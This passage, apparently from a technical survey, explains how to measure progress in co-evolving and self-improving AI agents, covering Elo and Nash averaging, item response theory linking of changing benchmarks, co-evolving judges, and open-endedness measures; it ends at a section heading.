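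These measurements of global progress used opponents from the end of the same run. Another test pitted robots from different versions of the experiment against each other. Predators from the main method scored higher against prey from the simplified and plain versions than against prey from the main method. Likewise, prey from the main method scored higher against predators from the other two versions than against predators from the main method. This supports the conclusion that the main method produced harder opponents, not just robots suited to their own run's history.

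### Elo ratings and a second rock

A master tournament produces a large table of results, which researchers often reduce to one rating per agent. The most familiar system is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, with larger changes for surprising results:

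$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij}-\hat p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions. If every agent in a group improves equally, their ratings need not change at all. Frozen copies of old agents can serve as anchors, because newer agents will then gain points by beating them.

Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) shows how Elo's predictions fail when this is false. If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for every match, even though the outcomes are certain.

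Now suppose that someone adds a second agent that always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If each pair plays once and a draw counts as half a win, the results are:

| Agent | Wins out of three | Rating with one rock | Rating with two rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2 | 0 | +92 |
| Each rock | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
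| Scissors | 1 | 0 | −92 |

Paper gains 92 points without changing, because the group now contains more rocks, which paper beats. The Elo ratings now imply that paper will beat scissors 74% of the time, although paper always loses to scissors. With ten rocks, paper's rating would be about +384. The same could happen in an archive of self-improving agents, where many versions may differ from a common ancestor by only a few lines of code. If matches between them determined their ratings, an agent that beat the largest family of similar versions would be overrated.

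Cycles also occur between strong agents. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed published results for eight Go programs and found a cycle among three of them. One version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version, the second version won all of its games against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each agent two extra numbers to represent its place in a cycle, predicted all three winners correctly.

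### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution to the problem of copies is Nash averaging. It begins by converting win probabilities into log-odds, $A_{ij}=\log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$, which are positive when $i$ is the favourite and zero for an even match. It then imagines a game in which two people each choose an agent to play for them, possibly at random from a mixture. The method looks for a mixture $q^*$ that no agent can beat on average. If several exist, it takes the one that spreads its choices most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average log-odds against this mixture:

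$$n_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,q^*_j.$$

For rock, paper and scissors, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one-third, and all three get a rating of zero. If a second rock is added, the two rocks split rock's third and get one-sixth each. Paper and scissors keep their weights, and every rating is still zero. If the agents can instead be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, all the weight goes to the best agent, and the rating measures how well the others do against it.

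The method also works for agents and tasks, with one side choosing agents and the other choosing tasks that are hard for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs, which suggests that those programs had seemed superior partly because of which games the benchmark included. The exact tie is less informative because the method always gives the same rating to every player with a positive weight in the mixture.

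*Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging rediscovered and extended an idea from voting theory called maximal lotteries. It also notes that resistance to copies now matters for language models because many test prompts measure overlapping skills. But a tester may want some repetition. If an agent will handle refunds far more often than complaints, its evaluation should probably give refunds more weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) says that Nash averaging has no way to set such weights and may base its ratings on only a few tasks even when many are available.

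Small changes in the results can abruptly shift the weights that Nash averaging assigns to agents. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, two agents share nearly all the weight until a slight change gives all of it to one of them. The ratings also depend on which agents the tester includes. Similar agents may share a weakness that none of them exposes, and Nash averaging cannot detect a weakness that never affects a result.

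### Games that combine a ladder with cycles

Elo works well when skill forms a ladder but poorly when strategies form cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) found in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that many games people play have both. They compare these games to a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. The shape is narrow at both ends because very weak strategies lose to almost everything and very strong ones leave little room for counter-strategies. It is wide in the middle, where many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

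Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies, so Czarnecki and colleagues used samples. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs with different strengths and random choices, including some players that tried to lose. They found the unbeatable mixture among these players, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. They used a group's position in this sequence to measure its strength and its size to measure the amount of cycling. The groups were largest in the middle, as predicted.

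This sampling method probably made the ladder easier to see, because the search programs had a strength setting. The StarCraft II players instead came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that strategy game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the AlphaStar data differed from the data for games such as Hex, because the number of cyclic relations correlated strongly with the strength of the strategies. The spinning top therefore describes several board games reasonably well but may not fit every competition.

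Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs to escape the cycles. They began with a small population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but in almost all the spinning-top games, populations above a certain size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategy. A single opponent was enough in an artificial game with a pure skill ladder, while no population size was enough in another dominated by cycles. A win over the previous version is therefore weak evidence of progress unless there is independent reason to believe that skill in that competition forms a ladder.

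### When one side wins every match

If one side becomes too strong, competition no longer shows which individuals are better. When all predators catch all prey, every predator has a perfect score and every prey has a score of zero, so selection has no differences to act on. Researchers call this disengagement or loss of gradient. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) uses "Red Queen effect" for this problem, so the term can have two meanings in the literature.

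Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, demonstrated disengagement in a simple game where an outside observer can measure true ability. Two populations of 25 strings, each string starting as 100 bits set to 0, evolved by mutation, and the string with more 1s won each match. Mutations in one population, the "parasites", favoured 1s over 0s by three to one, while mutations in the other, the "hosts", favoured neither. In a typical run, the parasites began to win every match, and both populations then lost 1s they had gained earlier, so the parasites' true ability declined while their win rate was perfect. One of these periods lasted about 250 generations.

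The remedy was to reward parasites that sometimes lost. If $x$ is a parasite's score as a share of the best parasite's score, its reward was

$$f(x)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.75$, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one gets the maximum reward of 1, while the best one gets 0.89. In the run that Cartlidge and Bullock present, this kept the populations in contact and let both reach a higher level. Lower values of $\lambda$ tended to leave the populations stuck below the best solution because they reduced the pressure to win.

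### Archives and fixed opponents

Keeping past opponents is a common remedy for both cycling and disengagement. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's "hall of fame" stores the best individual of each generation, and new agents are tested against both archived and current opponents. An agent that can no longer beat an old strategy therefore loses points.

An archive of past opponents encourages historical progress but may not lead to global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved some robots with such an archive, called a hall of fame, and others without one. The robots evolved with the archive improved more consistently against their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to robots evolved without it. They may have adapted too closely to the archived opponents, much as an agent can overfit to a benchmark that guides its search.

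Later evidence is more favourable to archives. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared three archive methods with a method that, like Simione and Nolfi's, filtered agents using opponents they had not trained against. Each method had a budget of 75 billion simulation steps. All four eventually produced global progress in predator and prey robots, but the filtering method performed best. The archives may have worked better than in earlier experiments partly because the study used a newer evolutionary algorithm.

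A tester can also add opponents that never change, as a fixed point of comparison. Casas describes a poker experiment by Jason Noble and Richard Watson that included hand-written reference strategies for this purpose. Such opponents stop being informative once the agents always beat them.

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) combine the two approaches by scoring agents against both the current population and a "marker" opponent, which the method replaces only when certain conditions hold. In rock, paper, scissors, adding the marker to their evolutionary method brought the players much closer to the ideal even mixture of the three moves. Two standard game-learning methods came closer still, and in a simple cooperation game the marker made no clear difference.

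### Models that set their own problems

The same tests apply when a language model writes problems for itself and trains on solving them. If the model adjusts the difficulty so that it always solves about half, its success rate stays the same whether or not it improves. The tester can save the problems and a copy of the model at several points during training, then have every copy attempt every set of problems, as in a master tournament. Suppose the final copy solves 85% of the first set and the first copy solves 15% of the final set. This would mean that the model has become better at solving its own early problems, and that the problems it writes have become harder for the original model.

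For this comparison, the tester must be able to check the answers independently. If the model also writes the answer key, the first copy might fail the final problems because the key has become wrong or the wording has become peculiar to that run. Testing on problems from a separate run would show whether the gain depends on the quirks of one run, and testing on held-out problems written by people would show whether it extends beyond model-written problems.

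## Benchmarks and evaluators that change with the agent

Some tests change during learning, such as the problems a model writes for itself. Developers also build tests that change, because an agent that keeps improving will eventually exhaust a fixed set of tasks. In one design, the tasks get harder while the standard of success stays the same. For example, the theorems become more difficult, but a proof is still either correct or incorrect. In another, the judge changes, so a paper that passes one month might fail the next.

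In both designs, raw scores from different times aren't comparable. If the tasks have become harder, the tester needs to estimate how much harder. If the judge has changed, the tester needs to rescore old work and find independent evidence that the new judge is better, since it could just be stricter.

### Linking scores from different tests

Suppose an agent takes one test in March and its descendant takes another in June, and the two tests share 20 tasks. The March agent solves 60% of the shared tasks and 50% of the others. The June agent solves 75% of the shared tasks and 50% of the others. The higher score on the shared tasks suggests that the agent has improved, so the unchanged score on the others suggests that those tasks were harder in June. The shared tasks act as an anchor because they stay the same while the agent and the other tasks change.

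Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, turns this reasoning into a common scale. It gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$. In the simplest version, the probability that the agent solves the task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

An agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. To link two tests that have each been taken by several agents, a tester can proceed as follows:

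1. Fit the model to each test separately. Each fit has an arbitrary zero point, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.
2. Compare the difficulties of the shared tasks. Suppose they average 0.3 on the March scale and −0.5 on the June scale. The tasks are the same, so the gap of 0.8 comes from the zero points.
3. Add 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the June scale.
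4. Compare the agents. If the March agent has an ability of 0 and the June agent has −0.2 on its own scale, the June agent's ability becomes 0.6. On a task of difficulty 0, the model predicts success rates of 50% and 65%.

Testing the same agents on different benchmarks can link the benchmarks' scores, even if they share no tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that the same language models can attempt every item in a benchmark, which is rarely feasible with human test-takers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses overlapping results to put many benchmarks and models on one scale.

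Such links are needed in practice. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and its scale has changed at least five more times without a change of name. Across those changes, the median ratio of a model's new score to its old one ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. A typical model's score could therefore drop from 50 to between 28 and 44 even though the model itself had not changed. To compare models over time, the study fitted an item-response model to the underlying benchmark results. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o helped link the periods because it had results on 17 items from 2024 to 2026.

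The method assumes that a more able agent is more likely to solve any given task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for exceptions, because some items favour particular models, and anchor tasks need to be checked for this. To compare translated benchmarks, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as its anchor the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings vary least between languages.

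If the shared anchor tasks also guide a self-improving agent's search, the agent can learn those tasks without improving on anything else. The link would then overestimate both the agent's ability and the difficulty of the new tasks. Evaluators should therefore keep anchor tasks out of the search.

### A proof benchmark that gets harder

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the standard of success fixed and changed the tasks. Their agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It can rewrite its own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the Lean checker or the code that records scores. The seed agent attempts each proof once and cannot repair a failed one.

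The active benchmark has 76 tasks at three levels: simple lemmas, competition problems from the miniF2F collection, and university-level problems from PutnamBench. After each generation, the system considers changing the benchmark, based on the results of the generation's best agent, the champion:

1. If the champion solves less than 30% of the tasks, the benchmark stays the same.
2. Otherwise, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved.
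3. It replaces each retired task with one from the next level if the champion has solved at least 70% of the tasks at the current level. If not, the new task comes from the same level.
4. The champion attempts the updated benchmark, and its two scores determine a new difficulty coefficient.

The coefficient $c$ starts at 1. If the champion scores $r_t$ on the old benchmark and $r_{t+1}$ on the new one, then

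$$c_{t+1}=c_t\times\frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}.$$

A minimum value for the denominator prevents extreme results. The search multiplies each agent's raw score by the current $c$ when it chooses parents. If the champion's raw score falls from 39% to 32%, $c$ rises from 1 to about 1.22, and the champion's rescaled score stays at 39%. Over 15 generations, $c$ rose to 3.17.

Li and colleagues compared this run with one that used a fixed benchmark throughout. They tested agents from both on 244 other miniF2F problems that neither search had used. The seed agent solved 12.7% of them, the best fixed-benchmark agent 32.0%, and the best co-evolving agent 45.1%. They argue that the fixed benchmark did too little to push the search toward broader abilities once the agent had mastered a stable group of tasks.

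The 13-point gap is about three standard errors if the two results are independent, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. But there was only one run of each kind, so the gap could reflect luck in the search. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the co-evolving run, counting the seed, and only two from the fixed-benchmark run, which gave the co-evolving run more chances to produce a high score.

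The timing is another reason for caution. Agent c12, from generation 2 of the co-evolving run, already solved 38.9% of the held-out problems. By then the system could have updated the benchmark at most twice, replacing no more than 12 of its 76 tasks. So about half of the final lead over the fixed-benchmark run appeared before the benchmark had changed much.

The held-out results also show how well the difficulty coefficient worked. The rescaled scores below come from multiplying each agent's published raw score by the coefficient for its generation:

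| Agent | Generation | Active tasks solved | Coefficient $c$ | Rescaled score | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 28 of 76 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| c12 | 2 | 47 of 76 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| c52 | 9 | 25 of 76 | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| c99 | 13 | 22 of 76 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| c144 | 15 | 23 of 76 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

Agents c12 and c52 have almost the same rescaled score, but c52 did slightly worse than the seed on the held-out problems. Agent c52 may have adapted too closely to the active benchmark, or the coefficient may have overstated how hard that benchmark had become. Without this fixed test, c52 would have looked much better than the seed.

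### Errors from a single champion

Li and colleagues treat any fall in the champion's score as a rise in difficulty. But the champion is the highest scorer of its generation, so its score is subject to selection bias. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how large this bias could be.

Suppose a generation contains three equally good agents, each with a 40% chance of solving any of 76 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the highest of the three scores will average about 45%. If that agent then gets a new set of results on equally hard tasks, its expected score is 40%. The update would multiply $c$ by about 1.12 even though the difficulty had not changed. The coefficient rose 11 times in the actual run, and 11 errors of this size would multiply it by about 3.4.

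The real error was probably much smaller. At least 70 of the 76 tasks stayed the same at each update, and the model ran with settings that make its output nearly repeatable, so most of a champion's lucky results would have carried over to the new benchmark. But the coefficient $c$ depended on few tasks. The published figures imply that the champion solved 23 tasks before the last update and 20 after it. One more or one fewer success after the update would have changed $c$ by about 5%, and that error would have affected every later score.

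A single multiplier also assumes that harder tasks reduce every agent's score by the same proportion. Under item response theory, making all tasks harder by the same amount reduces a weaker agent's score by a larger proportion. If the champion falls from 80% to 60%, an agent that scored 40% should fall to 20%. The champion's ratio gives $c = 1.33$, which raises the weaker agent's new score only to 27%, not to its original 40%.

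Rerunning several agents after each update would reduce both problems, especially if the agents differed in strength and the tester chose them without looking at their latest scores. The tester could also use the 70 or more tasks that consecutive benchmarks share, although those tasks guide the search, so the agents it produces may do unusually well on them.

Iacob and colleagues tested a simpler form of hardening with repeated runs. They used the robot task from *Hyperagents*, which has training on walking and a fixed test on jumping. In one condition, the search gradually added wider obstacles to the robot's path. The average torso height on the jumping test was 0.365 metres for the five searches with obstacles and 0.306 metres for the five without. All five searches with obstacles led to jumps, compared with three of the five without. This is encouraging, but five searches per condition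 are too few to establish a difference in how often they succeed.

### Tests that rewrite their tasks and checks

Li and colleagues drew new tasks from an existing pool, whereas *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. Its system, CUA-SEE, starts from 100 tasks in desktop programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. After each round, it analyzes what several agents did and rewrites the tasks to be harder or to use more of the software's features. Each new task keeps the main requirement of the task it came from, but the details and surrounding steps may change.

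A program checks the software's final state and gives partial credit for each requirement the agent met. For a rewritten task, the system keeps the old checks that still apply, changes or removes others, and adds new ones. One model then produces a correct final state without seeing the checks, which helps reveal checks that are missing or wrong.

The agents in this experiment did not improve themselves. That makes the result easier to interpret, because a fall in an unchanged agent's score must come from the test or from chance. Three agents' results guided the rewriting, and two others took the tests without influencing them:

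| Agent | Guided the rewriting | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 1 ÷ round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Yes | 64.8 | 53.6 | 1.21 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | Yes | 61.7 | 44.6 | 1.38 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Yes | 61.2 | 49.3 | 1.24 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | No | 59.5 | 46.1 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.0 | 44.0 | 1.27 |

The average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5. The agents that guided the rewriting lost an average of 13.4 points and the others lost 12.7, so the new tasks were not just aimed at the weaknesses of the three guiding agents. The last column shows the difficulty coefficient calculated with each agent as the only anchor. It ranges from 1.21 to 1.38, partly because of chance and partly because the new tasks suit some agents better than others. Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second place to fourth.

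Scores on the original tasks are harder to compare with scores from the later rounds of rewritten tasks, because the original checks gave credit only for complete success. The agents averaged 77.6 on the original tasks and 60.6 in round 1, but that drop combines harder tasks with a different way of scoring.

Even after round 1, scores could have fallen because the checks became stricter rather than because the tasks became harder. Wang and colleagues had people judge 400 of Kimi's attempts, and the automatic checks matched their judgments 84% of the time. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds, so deteriorating checks probably don't explain the lower scores. The average attempt also grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps, which doesn't depend on the checks. But agents could take only 50 steps, and Qwen averaged 47.1 in the last round, so some of the fall may reflect the step limit rather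 than an inability to do the tasks.

### When further hardening stops helping

Researchers were adding models' failures to tests before self-improving agents became common. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls such a test a dynamic benchmark and describes the hope that models will make steady progress by learning from their mistakes. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how far that progress can go.

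In Shirali and colleagues' basic model, developers train a classifier that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the current test. Annotators then find all the cases it gets wrong, and the next test combines those failures with the earlier material in equal parts. The final system takes a majority vote among the classifiers from all rounds. The researchers measure its error on the full range of relevant cases, which never changes.

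Three rounds can reduce the error from about $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose the starting test represents the full range of cases well. Half of the second test consists of the first classifier's failures. The second classifier gets at most $\varepsilon$ of that test wrong, so it gets at most $2\varepsilon$ of those failures wrong. The failures make up at most $\varepsilon$ of all cases, so both classifiers are wrong on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of them. Similar reasoning gives $3\varepsilon^2$ and $6\varepsilon^2$ for the other two pairs. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are, so its error is at most $11\varepsilon^2$, or 0.11% when $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

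Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error can remain at $\varepsilon^2/8$ or higher, however many rounds are run. One reason is that each new set of failures makes the earlier sets a smaller share of the test. After about 100 rounds, each set makes up roughly 1% of the test, so a classifier could get an entire set wrong and still meet a 1% error target.

This is a worst-case result, so they also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 images and on a collection of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero on both, although a perfect classifier existed. A more complicated design, which repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results, can reduce the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, but it needs nine rounds of annotation.

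Wrong labels make the problem worse. No classifier can reliably predict random answers, so annotators will keep collecting those cases as failures, and the test will fill up with them. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are impossible because of faulty checks, and an agent solves 90% of the other 95. A new test made only from its failures would contain about 9.5 sound tasks and 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share would rise from 5% to 34%. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, but it can't keep faulty tasks from accumulating. If a theorem is false because someone wrote it down incorrectly, no agent will prove it, and Li and colleagues' rule will never retire it.

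Self-improving agents usually rewrite one program instead of taking a vote among many, so three rounds is not a general limit for them, but forgetting may still affect them. Li and colleagues' system removes tasks that every agent can solve, so a later agent's score doesn't drop if it can no longer solve them. Such forgetting might explain why c52 did so poorly on the held-out problems, although the study did not test this. Keeping a sample of retired tasks in the benchmark would reveal this forgetting.

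### Changing the judge

Harder tasks still need a reliable way to score the work. Lean can check a proof, but no program can determine whether a scientific paper is good. For tasks like paper writing, the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses learned judges and improves those judges during the search.

Each version in its archive contains several agents that share code, such as one that writes papers and one that reviews them. The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, a frozen copy of one reviewer grades every paper, so all the grades in that epoch follow the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is papers with accept-or-reject decisions, and for proof graders, it is proofs graded by people. Code reviewers for DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software tasks,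 have to identify which patches passed the tests.

At the end of an epoch, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the anchor. The score is a cautious estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, the 5th percentile of its plausible values. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The second reviewer would win despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

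The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. Scores from software tests remain, because a new reviewer doesn't affect them. The system also keeps the old papers, and the new reviewer grades them when the search returns to the agents that wrote them. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents. The system can replace the reviewer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which keeps the total rescoring below twice the number of evaluations in the search.

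The anchor limits how far a reviewer can drift, but only to the extent that the accuracy estimates are reliable. If each estimate could be off by 5 points, a replacement could be up to 10 points less accurate than the reviewer it replaced. Repeatedly choosing reviewers using the same examples also introduces selection bias.

#### Results on software tasks

On DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues compared their co-evolving search with a similar search that had no learned reviewer and used only the software tests. Both ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The best coder from the co-evolving search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the other search solved 21 (75.0%). With one search of each kind, a difference of two tasks is weak evidence that co-evolution helps. On Polyglot, the corresponding scores were 71.7% and 69.9% of 166 tasks, a difference of three tasks.

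A better judge also probably doesn't explain the DeepSWE result. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so its verdicts gave the search little information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it took over after the search had produced the winning coder. It was also too harsh, accepting only 35% of the patches that passed. Co-evolution may have helped through shared code instead. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected code that both the coder and the reviewer used, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly.

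#### Why some agents have no overall winner

Coders and reviewers each have an anchor. For coders, it is the software tests, which stay the same throughout the search. Paper writers have no anchor, because their only scores come from whichever reviewer is in place. Suppose one writer gets 80% of its papers accepted in the first epoch and another gets 50% accepted in the second, under a stricter reviewer. Those scores don't show which writer is better. The second reviewer could grade both writers to rank them, but a third reviewer might reverse the ranking.

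Iacob and colleagues therefore chose a best writer for each epoch and had a fixed panel of four automated reviewers grade the papers afterwards. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best co-evolved writer and 21.8% of those by a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer. Individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the co-evolved writer's papers, but each accepted more of its papers than of the other writer's. One reviewer came from the co-evolving search itself, but excluding it leaves a similar gap, with averages of 43.7% and 25.7%.

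The same check changes the result for proof writing. A panel of three graders gave the best co-evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed prover 4.07. Without the grader that had co-evolved with the first prover, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. An agent can learn to score well with the particular grader used in its training, so that grader should not help decide whether the agent has improved.

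Fixed reviewers also have problems. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same reviewer throughout another experiment, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Fixed reviewers also favoured machine-written papers, and one accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted similar shares of machine-written and human-written papers, but its accuracy on the human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%.

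This correction assumes that the previous reviewer was wrong to accept those papers, which no human had checked. It also changes the standard for choosing reviewers whenever the set of rejected papers changes. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty in a blog post about the system. The anchor prevents drift, but it also limits the judge to what the anchor can already measure.

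### Keeping a fixed snapshot

A developer can use both a changing test and a fixed one. The changing test can guide the search because it keeps supplying tasks that distinguish the current agents. A fixed snapshot, held out from the search, can show whether later agents are better than earlier ones. Li and colleagues used their 244 held-out problems for this comparison.

Another check is to run a small master tournament, in which saved agents are tested on saved versions of the changing benchmark. In the Lean study, running the seed and the final agent on the first and last benchmarks would take 304 attempts, compared with up to 3,420 for evaluating new agents during the search. If the final agent did better than the seed on both benchmarks, the improvement would not depend on the difficulty coefficient. The seed's score on the last benchmark would also give a second estimate of how much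 harder the tasks had become.

If an agent improves on the changing test but not on the snapshot, it may have adapted to the newer tasks, or the link between scores may have drifted. The snapshot could also be saturated, or too different from the newer tasks to register a real improvement. Running the seed on the newer tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Before retiring a nearly saturated snapshot, the tester should run the same varied group of agents on it and its successor, so that later scores can be linked to earlier ones. Each link adds some error, which is a reason to replace snapshots rarely. When the judge changes, a fixed collection of saved work with human grades serves the same purpose. The collection should include recent work by the agents, because a judge that grades human-written papers accurately may grade machine-written ones poorly.

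## Measures of open-endedness

A fixed benchmark needs tasks written in advance, but some systems invent tasks that nobody can list before the run. A tester could still ask whether the system keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by them, which is the usual meaning of open-endedness. A tester could also count the new things that last or the new tasks the system solves, or test its agents on a sample of all the tasks it could generate.

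### New yet learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned the first idea into a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be papers, programs, tasks or versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts tries to predict artifact number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the size of the error. The sequence is novel if

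$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

From any fixed point, in other words, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. These invented errors, for a student who reads another lab's papers, fit both conditions:

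| Papers read so far | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row (novelty) and fall down each column (learnability). A tester could fill in such a table by saving copies of a predictive model during a run and testing each copy on later artifacts.

Random noise is not open-ended under this definition. Someone watching static on a television soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, the viewer keeps being surprised, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one. A measure of novelty therefore needs the second condition, that earlier observations help predict later ones. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) points out that Shannon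 entropy, a standard measure of information, rates pure noise as the most informative signal.

A program that prints ever longer sums is not open-ended to an observer who can add. The observer can predict every answer from its question, so the answers are never new. If the observer must also predict the random digits in the questions, longer sums are harder to predict, but reading earlier sums doesn't help, so the list isn't learnable. A child who is still learning to carry digits might find the list both new and learnable for a while.

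Hughes and colleagues give scientific literature as their example of an open-ended system. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each would be less surprising after reading the work that led to it. A reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would stop learning early. Whether AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, is open-ended also depends on the observer. An observer who already knew perfect play would find none of its strategies new, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, but their definition allows any observer.

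The definition is difficult to apply strictly. Every extra paper has to reduce the error, so one irrelevant paper would break the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues therefore also suggest a version in which an extra paper only has to be unlikely to increase the error. The novelty condition, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, because errors that keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on, would meet it forever. No finite run can show that novelty will continue, so an observer can only call a system open-ended up to some time horizon.

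These measures also describe what an observer has already learned. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that a self-improving system needs to predict what will be learnable before spending computation on it.

### Counting what persists

Researchers in artificial life, who build digital worlds in which programs evolve, had an earlier measure that needs no observer to make predictions. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used what they called evolutionary activity. The researcher chooses a kind of component to follow, such as a distinct genotype, and each component gains activity for as long as it stays in the population. Three statistics summarise the result:

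- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **New activity** measures how much new components contribute once they have lasted long enough to pass a threshold.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the total activity of the components present, divided by their number.

Some components last through luck, so researchers run a "shadow" copy of the system in which selection is random, and count only activity beyond what the shadow produces.

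If no new component passes the threshold, the system shows no adaptive evolution. If new components keep passing it while diversity and mean cumulative activity level off, the evolution is bounded. If either of those statistics keeps growing as well, the evolution is unbounded. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the fossil record of the last half-billion years falls clearly into the unbounded class, while the digital worlds Echo and Tierra do not.

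The statistics show that new components last, but not what they are good for. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) recommends the test but notes that it cannot distinguish traits that build on earlier ones from recombinations of old traits. The test would also be hard to apply to self-improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent in its archive, so a tool in any of them would gain activity forever, even if no agent used it. A tester would have to count only the tools that new agents inherit and use, then compare the counts with those from a shadow run that chooses parents at random.

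### POET and its count of solved courses

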